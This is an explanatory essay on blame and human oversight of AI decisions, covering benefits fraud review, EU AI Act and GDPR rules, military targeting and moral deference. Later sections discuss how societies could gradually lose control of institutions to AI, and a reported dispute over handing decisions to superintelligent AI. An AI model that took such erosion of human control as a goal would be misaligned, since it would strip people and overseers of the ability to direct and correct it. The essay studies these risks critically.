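People blamed humans more than AI for the same decision. When a human told an AI to make money and the AI decided to hack banks, the AI's blame averaged 74. When the roles were reversed, the human's blame averaged 94.

The two sets of experiments are reasonably consistent. People seem to blame an AI when they know it chose the harmful means, and to blame the nearest human when they don't know who did what. If so, people like the ward manager will tend to get more of the blame when logs are poor.

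Nyilasy and colleagues found that people gave the human more responsibility partly because they saw the AI as less autonomous. Whether they thought the AI had a mind made no detectable difference. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that seeing a mind in an AI does affect how people assign responsibility. In one experiment, 101 people divided up the responsibility after an AI showed violent videos to a small child. Those who read that the AI was called Tony, liked playing the guitar and could make intentional decisions gave it 10% of the responsibility and the company 23%. For an AI without this description, the figures were 6% and 29%.

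These differences were significant only by a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test. When participants in another experiment rated each party separately, the AI's rating rose but nobody else's fell, so the company may benefit only when people have to divide a fixed total. The findings about minds may not conflict either, because an AI that "can make intentional decisions" also sounds more autonomous.

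All of these experiments asked for opinions about imaginary cases, but Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let people punish others for real decisions. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to an environmental charity. Some first read advice from an AI or a human. Then 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

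| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| AI recommended the selfish choice | 4.33 |
| Human recommended the selfish choice | 4.35 |
| AI recommended the generous choice | 6.03 |
| Human recommended the generous choice | 6.21 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI or a person. Evaluators considered people slightly more responsible for following an AI than for following a human, by about two points out of 100, but didn't punish them more. Following an AI's advice seems to be about as weak an excuse as following a person's.

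### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* in 2019 for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

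One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made errors that stalled the plane. But they had to take over suddenly, with confusing information, and automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Workers can be in a similar position before anything goes wrong. According to SmarterArticles, *From Tool to Agent* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 Americans in healthcare, finance and management to identify three roles that AI plays at work. As an assistant, the AI supports a worker who makes the final decision. As a manager, it produces a schedule or allocation, and workers must justify any departure from it. As an "arbiter", it makes a decision such as refusing a loan, and the worker has to explain the refusal.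 "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one finance worker said. The paper calls this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because the worker remains accountable after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI, though 16 interviews are too few to show how common the asymmetry is.

### When it is fair to name one person

Businesses often hear that they should name one person as accountable for each AI agent or decision. SmarterArticles describes guidance from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group that recommends both this and sharing responsibility among the developers, the company that uses the agent and the people who define its tasks. Companies may only name a person, because that is much easier than sharing responsibility properly.

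Naming someone as responsible would tell Ruth whom to ask about the email. It would also give that person a reason to look for problems in advance, which would help to close the active responsibility gap. Before the manager can fairly be expected to answer Ruth's questions, they need access to the agent's records and help from people who understand them. To deserve blame, they must also have had a realistic chance to recognise the danger and the authority to do something about it. A hospital director who chose the agent and set its permissions would meet these conditions much better than a ward manager who had to use it.

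People can also agree to take responsibility for more than they control, as government ministers sometimes do for their departments. But ministers knowingly accept the risk of being blamed and receive a good deal of power in return, while a loan officer whose employer adds "AI owner" to their job description may receive nothing in return.

The loan officer's responsibility depends on what they can change. Suppose the AI didn't take into account that a medical emergency caused a customer's bankruptcy. If the officer could have recorded this and had a colleague reconsider the loan, but didn't, it is fair to ask why. If the officer can only read out the AI's decision, the customer needs to speak to someone who can change it.

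## Human approval of AI decisions in public institutions

Many public bodies require an official to approve an AI system's recommendation before it takes effect. The signature shows that the official could have stopped the decision, but they may have signed without forming their own view.

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to look for fraud. The system finds that Leila, who receives a disability benefit, gets money from a café every month, and it recommends suspending the benefit for undeclared work. The money is really from her brother, who owns the café and helps with her rent. An official has to approve the suspension.

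### What the approver sees, and for how long

If the official's screen shows only "undeclared earnings, high confidence, suspend", they are free to reject the recommendation but have no reason to. If they could also see the bank statements, they might notice that the payments continued while Leila was in hospital. Reviewers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs would have had a similar problem if they saw only the model's reasons for cancelling a contract.

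Suppose the official has to clear 120 recommendations in a seven-hour day, and checking a file properly, including the bank statements, takes 20 minutes. They could check 21 files and approve the other 99 unread. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, six of the day's recommendations are mistaken, and the official will check about one of them. Choosing the files that look most doubtful would help only if the mistaken recommendations look doubtful, and the one in Leila's case doesn't.

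The official may not learn much from experience either. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted their reliance on a chatbot when they found out quickly whether it had been right. The official gets no such feedback when a claimant gives up without appealing.

Officials who can override software may rarely do so, as happened in Poland's job centres. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Critics blamed a lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. But clerks may also have thought many of the results were right, so the low rate doesn't prove that they had stopped thinking. A clerk who disagreed could also have avoided an override by entering someone's answers differently to get another result. Poland scrapped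 the system in 2019.

### What it costs to disagree

Agencies often ask officials to justify a decision only when they depart from the recommendation. Suppose the official thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI is wrong about Leila. To keep things simple, suppose that overriding a wrong recommendation does one unit of good and overriding a right one does one unit of harm. Overriding then has an expected value of

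*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

which is positive when *p* is above 0.5. Now add a personal cost *c* for writing the justification and answering a supervisor's questions. An official who gives this cost its full weight will override only if 2*p* − 1 > *c*, or

*p* > (1 + *c*)/2

If *c* is 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.7, so an official who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong will still approve the suspension. The official has weighed the reasons and reached a conclusion, but the rule interferes with acting on it. Training the official to think harder would therefore not help much.

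When officials must give reasons for overriding an AI's recommendation but not for approving it, the file of someone who lost her benefit may contain only the recommendation, with no explanation of why the official agreed. Overriding is also harder than approving, both because it requires reasons and because an official who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong can't blame its recommendation. Managers may read a low override rate as evidence that the AI is accurate, when it partly reflects this difficulty.

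There are good reasons to examine overrides. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants whom a risk score rated low or moderate risk, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges were more likely to depart from the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Making it easier to override a system also makes it easier to act on prejudice. Agencies could ask for reasons for approvals as well as overrides, but each approval would then take longer, and many agencies buy these systems to save time.

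### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons also saw that a person can approve a decision without controlling it. In 2013, the British group Article 36 began calling for *meaningful human control* over weapons. It argued that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target does not have such control. The phrase caught on partly because it was vague enough for many governments to accept.

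In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more precisely, using two conditions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later applied this definition to responsibility gaps.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, including the people and procedures around the software, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Parliament meant to stop people from claiming benefits while working, and did not object to a brother helping with the rent. If the agency would suspend Leila's benefit regardless of what the payments were for, its system fails to track Parliament's reason.

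The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also recognises their own moral responsibility for those effects. Suppose an engineer knows that the software often mistakes gifts for wages but thinks the decision is the official's responsibility. The official accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the error. Neither of them meets the condition, because the same person must have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility.

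On this account, a signature is neither sufficient nor necessary. A program that raises every pension by the rate of inflation each April might satisfy both conditions even if nobody approves individual payments, because the people who wrote the rule understood it and the program follows it.

It is less clear whose reasons a system should track when people disagree. A minister who wants to cut spending and a caseworker who wants to avoid hardship would set different thresholds for suspending a benefit. A system could track the minister's reasons perfectly and still treat claimants badly, so meaningful human control doesn't guarantee a just decision. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone deliberates about each case, and such deliberation matters most in situations the designers did not anticipate.

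### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These requirements mostly concern what the overseer can do. They don't cover how many cases one person may approve in a day or what happens to someone who keeps disagreeing. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This helps, but an agency could comply and still give the official only three and a half minutes per claimant.

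Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But national or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the most likely uses of these systems.

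None of these rules apply yet. They were due to cover high-risk systems from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, which is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| High-risk AI systems | Date from which Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as benefits, policing, migration and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, and some products themselves | 2 August 2028 |
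| Systems for public authorities that were on the market before the relevant date above | 2 August 2030 at the latest, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

Under the same regulation, organisations no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI and only have to support them in learning about it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

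The duty to enable awareness of automation bias may not achieve much even when it applies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider's warning in the manual does not change the workload, which the agency sets. They also point out that awareness is hard to enforce. A court can check whether an official attended a training course, but not whether the official kept it in mind when making a decision.

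### Article 22 of the data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which is already in force, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where the exception is consent or a contract, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

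The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. If any signature counts as intervention, the agency can avoid Article 22 by having the official approve 120 recommendations a day. EU data protection authorities have tried to close the loophole by issuing guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough.

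In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might cover an AI recommendation that officials almost always follow, though a recommendation made inside one agency differs from a score that one company sells to another.

Britain's version of the law has a similar test. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The quality of the official's review is therefore a legal question, which it would not be under an ordinary reading of "solely".

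In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, kept the article's structure, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that governments had agreed a position on the wider reform, which they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

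Both articles assume that people are owed a human decision, or at least a human check. Some litigants insist on this even when the machine is more accurate, and whether they are right to is a separate question.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argued in 2022 that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to algorithms too readily or override them badly. He also argued that requiring oversight that doesn't work gives governments a false sense of security and makes flawed systems look legitimate. An agency that might have hesitated to let an unreliable program judge disability claimants can adopt it by promising that an official will have the last word, and that official can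 then be blamed when something goes wrong.

Green therefore proposed *institutional oversight*. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. This moves most of the deliberation earlier, when people have more time and can still say no.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments in 2023, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that officials defer more to algorithms than to people, but it doesn't show that they review either kind of advice well. In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an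 algorithm or a person. The civil servants showed no such pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made them more careful.

In 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge whether defendants were guilty with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, especially if they saw it before forming a view. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI's recommendations about as often as a fair one's, which raises doubts about a law that relies on people to catch discrimination.

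Green's second claim is harder to test because it depends on what governments would have done without oversight rules. Some would have dropped bad systems, and others would have run them with no official involved. For the second group, an overworked official who catches one mistake in six is an improvement. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, makes the more modest complaint that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

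### Keeping moral agency with officials

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, are more optimistic. They think governments can use AI without losing track of who is responsible, provided they design for it.

Public administration restricted officials' moral judgement long before AI. The sociologist Max Weber compared a developed bureaucracy to a machine, and thought that an ideal civil servant would carry out an order as if it agreed with their own convictions. In return, officials who follow the rules escape most of the blame for the results. So when AI takes over a routine decision, it may displace less deliberation than it seems to.

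But bureaucracies also depend on the judgement left to officials. No law can anticipate every case, so somebody has to decide, for example, whether a brother's help with the rent counts as income. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that differences in officials' moral outlooks matter. A strict caseworker and a lenient one correct each other, and officials sometimes question an instruction or blow the whistle. This contributes to what Schmitz and Bryson call *stewardship*, the long-term stability that a civil service provides. They contrast it with *legitimacy*, which comes from faithfully carrying out the laws that elected representatives pass. Replacing many officials with one widely used AI system could improve legitimacy but damage stewardship.

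Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI can take an official's place in the chain of responsibility. Discipline works on people because they have lasting concerns, such as their jobs and their freedom. A developer can make an AI system respond to penalties, but can delete that response just as easily. If people treat the system as responsible anyway, they create an *ethics sink*, a responsibility gap they don't notice because they have mistaken the AI for a moral agent.

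They don't think AI is simply a tool either, because the newest systems are general-purpose, act with some autonomy and reach into many parts of an organisation. They compare AI instead to a bureaucracy's infrastructure, such as its procedures and files. An official can cite an AI's output in defence of a decision, just as they might cite a precedent, and remain responsible for it. This leads to three rules:

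1. Keep clear and just lines of accountability that end with people. Those people need room to decide differently as well as something to lose, whereas someone in a moral crumple zone has only something to lose.
2. Make sure that officials can verify the AI's outputs.
3. Use AI only where it harms neither legitimacy nor stewardship.

The second rule depends on a distinction between understanding how a system works and checking whether it works. If an AI lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can compare the list with the documents without knowing anything about neural networks. Schmitz and Bryson believe such checks are always possible in a bureaucracy, because the laws it applies and the decisions it produces are in human language.

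That seems too confident. The official can find out what Leila's payments were for with a phone call, but can't verify a prediction that she will commit fraud next year, however clearly the system words it. If the agency acts on the prediction, nobody may ever learn whether it was right. If applied strictly, the second rule would exclude many of the risk scores that governments already use. That may be an advantage, but it makes the framework more restrictive than its optimistic presentation suggests.

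The comparison with infrastructure also needs care. Schmitz and Bryson want AI to have no role in setting an institution's direction, but whoever chooses how suspicious a payment must be before the software flags it affects more claimants than any caseworker does. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge that digital systems tend to move discretion from many front-line officials to a few designers and analysts. Their first rule would have to apply to those designers and analysts too, although claimants rarely know who they are.

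### Decisions to kill

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 won't apply to an officer who approves an air strike. Yet people may be just as ready to defer to AI when lives are at stake.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants imagined operating an armed drone. To make the task feel serious, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a strike can cause. They then saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

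When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer in more than half of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. This made them considerably less accurate, since their first answers had been much better than chance and the robot's were worthless. They also felt more confident when the robot agreed with them. The robot's influence was the same whether it was in the room or on a screen, and a more humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive.

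These people had the power to override their adviser and had already formed a judgement, so they did more than approve whatever appeared on the screen. They reached their own answer and then gave it up. However, they were not soldiers, and like the people in the puzzle experiments, they didn't know that their adviser was unreliable. It was also reasonable for them to doubt their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. Still, the experiments show that asking people to decide first doesn't always protect their judgement.

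Officials who approve AI decisions may have very little time to review each one. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that some officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

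The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks better procedures would not address the main problem. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026) traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. Being responsible means answering to other people, including those one may kill, and so regarding them as human beings rather than data points. Debates about "responsible AI" are mostly about how to make a weapon comply with the laws of war. That question is worth asking, but a lawful attack can still be wrong. A military that considers only compliance may never ask whether its new technology is making the future more violent.

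If Schwarz is right, even a perfectly informed approver with plenty of time could fail by treating the decision as a checklist. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly distinguishes following rules from exercising judgement, and adds that being able to trace a decision is not the same as being accountable for it. For example, a log can show when an officer pressed the button, but not whether they thought about who was in the building.

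Schwarz's standard is hard to build into an institution, though, because an inspector can test whether a target list meets legal criteria but not whether an officer truly regarded the people on it as human. Soldiers killed at a distance and thought of enemies as numbers long before AI, but the speed is new. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, worries about large-scale violence "at machine-speed". A commander who has to approve hundreds of targets a day can't give each one the attention this standard requires.

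Others propose institutional remedies. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) proposes safeguards that might have prevented eight documented failures between 1988 and 2025. They include named accountability roles, audits with secret tests that developers can't prepare for, and stricter thresholds for some deployments than for others. Each addresses a documented type of failure, but none is enough alone. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* suggests oversight bodies that would take responsibility for AI-influenced decisions about going to war. This would at least give the public someone to question, but a body that only accepts responsibility afterwards would not restore any judgement to the original decision.

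In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett (2026) would authorise AI systems for combat if the systems give clear, explainable reasons for their actions. They also warn that AI's apparent precision and neutrality can hide moral disengagement. This warning also applies to the systems' reasons, because a fluent explanation can make the choice of target seem better justified than it is.

### How reasonable handovers add up

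A person could approve a decision without really judging it. People could also gradually lose control of a whole institution, through changes that each make sense on their own.

Suppose the benefits agency first uses AI to summarise files, which saves hours of reading. Next it has the system recommend decisions, and the error rate falls. Since approving a recommendation is quick, the agency halves the number of caseworkers. Appeals pile up, so a second AI system sorts them. Later, the policy team uses a third system to analyse fraud, with data from the first system's decisions. Any manager could defend each of these steps. But when a new minister wants to change how the agency treats help from relatives, nobody left on the staff can explain the current practice or run the service while somebody finds out.

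In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how a whole society could lose influence over its institutions, even if no AI seizes power and no one intends the outcome. Governments have served their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI does most of this work, people lose that leverage even if elections continue. People could lose influence over the economy and culture in the same way, and each loss could speed up the others. For example, a government whose revenue comes mainly from AI companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters.

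Connections between organisations could make the process harder to stop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: agents controlled by one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. As agents deal with more outsiders, their interactions can cause failures that no single organisation can prevent. The agency might review its own agent perfectly and still not control how that agent interacts with those of banks and landlords. The report also warns that human oversight can be overwhelmed faster than people can intervene.

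One objection is that AI could give elected governments more control. A minister who now has to persuade thousands of caseworkers to apply a new rule could instead put it into effect overnight by changing the software. Schmitz and Bryson think that good records and consistent decisions could make a bureaucracy easier to direct. But they also worry that if a government with bad intentions inherited such a system, there would be fewer officials to resist that government. People would then lose collective control to a few other people using AI, rather than to the AI itself.

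Gradual loss of control is also hard to detect early. Societies have delegated a great deal to central banks, courts and large companies while keeping some power to direct them, so an accumulation of handovers doesn't prove that control is slipping. Stronger evidence would be an agency that could no longer feasibly reverse a handover, for example because it had dismissed everyone who knew the work. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how far the process has gone.

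### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of several AI companies have argued in public about the extreme case, in which people deliberately give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, AI far more capable than any human. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will do this and, in many cases, should. The article cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

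Amodei called the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, differs from one that governs society. Axios stood by its story.

The views that Axios attributed to employees are not the company's stated position. They also combine a prediction with a recommendation, though someone can expect people to hand over power and still think it would be a disaster. The executives compete with each other, so all had commercial reasons to appear to support human control. Their statements don't settle how much everyday judgement their own products should take over.

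Amodei's distinction is sound for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can take a taxi next time. It is harder to apply to a public agency. Deciding whether to suspend Leila's benefit looks like a task, but a system that decides a million such cases also determines in practice what disability benefits law means. Keeping the system subject to democratic processes would then depend partly on the agency still employing people who could decide those cases without it.

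## Whether to defer to an AI that judges better

Many objections to relying on AI depend on it sometimes being wrong, as the chatbot was in the puzzle experiments and the fraud software was about Leila. But suppose a person knows that an AI gives better moral advice than they could work out alone. Then it is less obvious that there is anything wrong with simply following that advice.

### Google Morals

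In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. A diner who wonders whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of an animal types in the question and gets the answer. Howell sees no problem with relying on his phone to get around New York, but he thinks there is something wrong with relying on Google Morals, even for someone who knows it is reliable.

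Philosophers call this *moral deference*, adopting a moral judgement because someone or something else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. For Howell, whether a person is deferring depends on what sustains the belief. If the diner reads an explanation, is convinced by its reasons and would now hold the view without the app, they have taken advice but are not deferring. Chatbots usually give reasons with their verdicts, so two people can receive the same advice even though only one of them defers.

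Howell finds deference most troubling when people ask what to value in the first place. Other cases trouble him less. Someone who stops eating an animal because a scientist says it can suffer may be deferring only about a fact. Someone who asks a priest how to be honest with their parents without dishonouring them wants help applying values they already have. Howell also thinks that young children have to defer, that sociopaths often should, and that ordinary adults should in some emergencies.

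### A judge with a better adviser

Suppose the benefits agency now accepts that Leila's brother was giving her money, but says she should have declared it and orders her to repay a year's benefit. She appeals to a judge, who can cancel the debt if collecting it would be unfair. An AI reads the file and recommends what to do. The court has tested it on old appeals, counting an answer as right if it matched what a panel of senior judges decided after spending a week on the case. The AI was right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the judge working alone.

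If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge and the AI will disagree about 230 of every 1,000 appeals. The AI will be right in 190 of those and the judge in 40. The judge will get 200 appeals wrong by always deciding alone and 50 by always following the AI. Unless the judge has some way to recognise the 40, overruling the AI will usually replace a right decision with a wrong one, and claimants will bear the consequences.

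### The case for following the AI

Joseph Raz gave the most general argument for following a better judge in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his view, a party normally has authority over a person who would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by weighing those reasons directly. The directive then replaces those reasons. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator defeat the purpose of arbitration if they reopen the dispute whenever they dislike the ruling.

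In Leila's case, the reasons include her poverty, what the agency told her and the need to treat claimants alike. The AI weighs the same reasons correctly more often than the judge does. By Raz's test, the judge should follow it, because weighing them again would bring back the mistakes the AI had avoided.

Raz was writing about authorities that issue directives, such as governments. It is doubtful that anyone could owe obedience to software, but his reasoning also applies to advice. He later added that an authority's directives bind people only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. This condition might leave people free to choose a spouse for themselves, but it is harder to see how it would leave a judge free to decide about somebody else's debt without deferring.

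Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Someone who knows a better judge may therefore be required to defer, and may deserve admiration for it. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, thinks Enoch goes too far but agrees that refusing to defer can be "unjustified recklessness". Even the Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, which opposes letting AI make people's moral judgements, acknowledges that refusing could look like negligence if algorithms avoided well-known human errors, such as caring more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of unseen ones.

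Deferring may also be much more ordinary than Google Morals suggests. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, describes an engaged couple who ask a friend, who has no stake in the answer, whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money towards the wedding. Some people judge better because they have had more practice. Sliwa compares noticing unfairness to reading X-rays, which people learn by seeing a lot of them, and suggests that someone with many siblings may be better at noticing unfairness than an only child. Jones and Schroeter (2014) add that people who trust themselves too much, and never take anyone's word about what matters, can derail a shared discussion.

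One reply is that people who take advice use it to guide their own thinking, whereas people who defer just believe what they are told. Sliwa answers that more thinking may make the couple's judgment worse, since they might talk themselves into the answer that saves them money.

Sliwa also explains why deferring does look bad in some cases. A man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. It is disturbing that he has to ask, but given that he doesn't know, it is good that he phones. A woman accepts that eating meat is wrong because a friend told her so. Sliwa thinks this looks bad because thoughtful people disagree about meat, so a different friend might have told her the opposite. It would be just as unwise to rely on one expert's word that a painting is a real Monet when other experts disagree.

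This second explanation is a weaker reason not to defer to an AI that judges well. If an AI had a proven record on disputed questions, the woman would have a reason to trust it over her friends. But proving a record requires known answers to check the AI's judgments against. The court could test its AI only on appeals where the senior judges reached a verdict, and the AI may be least reliable on the questions that divided them.

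### Moral understanding

Hills (2009) argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* that people who defer lack *moral understanding*, even if they end up with true beliefs. As Howell summarises her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also reason from the considerations to the verdict and back, in this case and in similar ones. A judge who knows only that Leila's debt should be cancelled may be unable to say whether it should still be cancelled if the gifts had been three times as large, or if the agency had warned her to declare them.

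Hills concludes that adults have strong reasons not to defer, though Knutzen notes that Hills allows for exceptions. Her argument probably does not support so strong a conclusion. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that taking a moral belief from someone else is less than ideal, but denies that people should therefore refuse to rely on others. Someone can act on good advice first and work out the reasons for it later.

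For this reason, Knutzen cares less about how people acquire a moral belief than about how they sustain it. Suppose a friend tells someone how far arctic foxes range, and twenty years later they still believe it only because the friend said so. That is fine, but if the friend told them that hunting the foxes to extinction would be wrong, and they still have no other reason for believing it, they have neglected something they should have thought about. A lack of understanding therefore counts mainly against a habit of deferring, though it can count against a single act of deferring when someone is owed reasons straight away, as Leila is.

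Understanding may also be less important than Hills thinks. Howell imagines Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it but can't explain why. She seems better than some of his other characters, who can explain everything but had to ask Google for their basic values. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills neglects first-hand experience. A judge who has been in debt might see what is unfair about Leila's case long before putting it into words.

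### Knowing who judges better

Sarah McGrath raises a different difficulty, which Howell discusses. To establish that an adviser has a good record on moral questions, people need to know the right answers, and if they know the answers they don't need the adviser.

Howell doubts that this problem is special to morality, since hardly anyone can check the work of a leading physicist. He also sees two ways around it. People can test an adviser on questions they can answer and then trust it on others, or they can take someone else's word that it is reliable. The judge in Leila's case takes someone else's word, while the senior judges did something like testing the adviser themselves.

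Both methods can fail with an AI. A system trained on past appeals might learn to agree with senior judges even where all of them were wrong. It would then score 95% on the test, and the test wouldn't reveal those errors. McGrath's difficulty applies to a single act as much as to a habit, because a judge who can't tell whether the AI is reliable has no good reason to follow it even once. The difficulty disappears if the judge can tell, but that is a lot to assume.

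*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simpler explanation for the unease, which is that deferring about morality resembles deferring to an equal, and that would be suspicious in any subject. If so, people should stop feeling uneasy once the adviser is clearly better than they are. Howell's unease about Google Morals persists, so he looks for the fault in the person using it.

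### Virtue

Gary, another of Howell's characters, wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust himself to know what it is, so he looks up every moral question on Google Morals and follows the answer. His actions are impeccable. But a generous person also has certain feelings and desires. Because Gary's belief is cut off from the rest of his character, he could learn from the app that he ought to give money away and still resent giving it.

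Howell thinks neither deferring nor the resulting act is necessarily wrong. A single act of deference may reveal a fault in the person, as when someone has to look up whether suffering is bad, but a judge who defers once about a hard appeal reveals very little. A habit is worse, because someone who defers habitually may never develop the feelings and motives they lack, although there is little direct evidence that people lose moral skill this way.

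Howell compares Gary to a doctor who constantly has to enter patients' symptoms into a computer. The doctor is good at looking things up, which is not the skill patients expect of a doctor. Patients might still reasonably prefer this doctor if the computer is more accurate. But virtue, unlike skill, depends on what a person wants, which helps Howell's argument. Someone can play superb tennis while wishing they were shopping, but someone who would rather shop than save a drowning child is not virtuous, however good they are at lifesaving.

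Enoch explains the unease in much the same way but still defends deferring. Good people respond directly to things like a stranger's pain, while people who defer respond only to the fact that something is wrong. On Sliwa's account of moral worth, responding to that fact can earn full credit, even if the person learned from someone else which act is right.

Other philosophers reject Howell's argument more directly. Sreenivasen (2023) thinks deferring to exceptionally virtuous people is easier to defend than moral deference in general, though it is unclear whether an AI could be an example of virtue. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that the objections from understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy all fail, but thinks a different, moderate objection succeeds.

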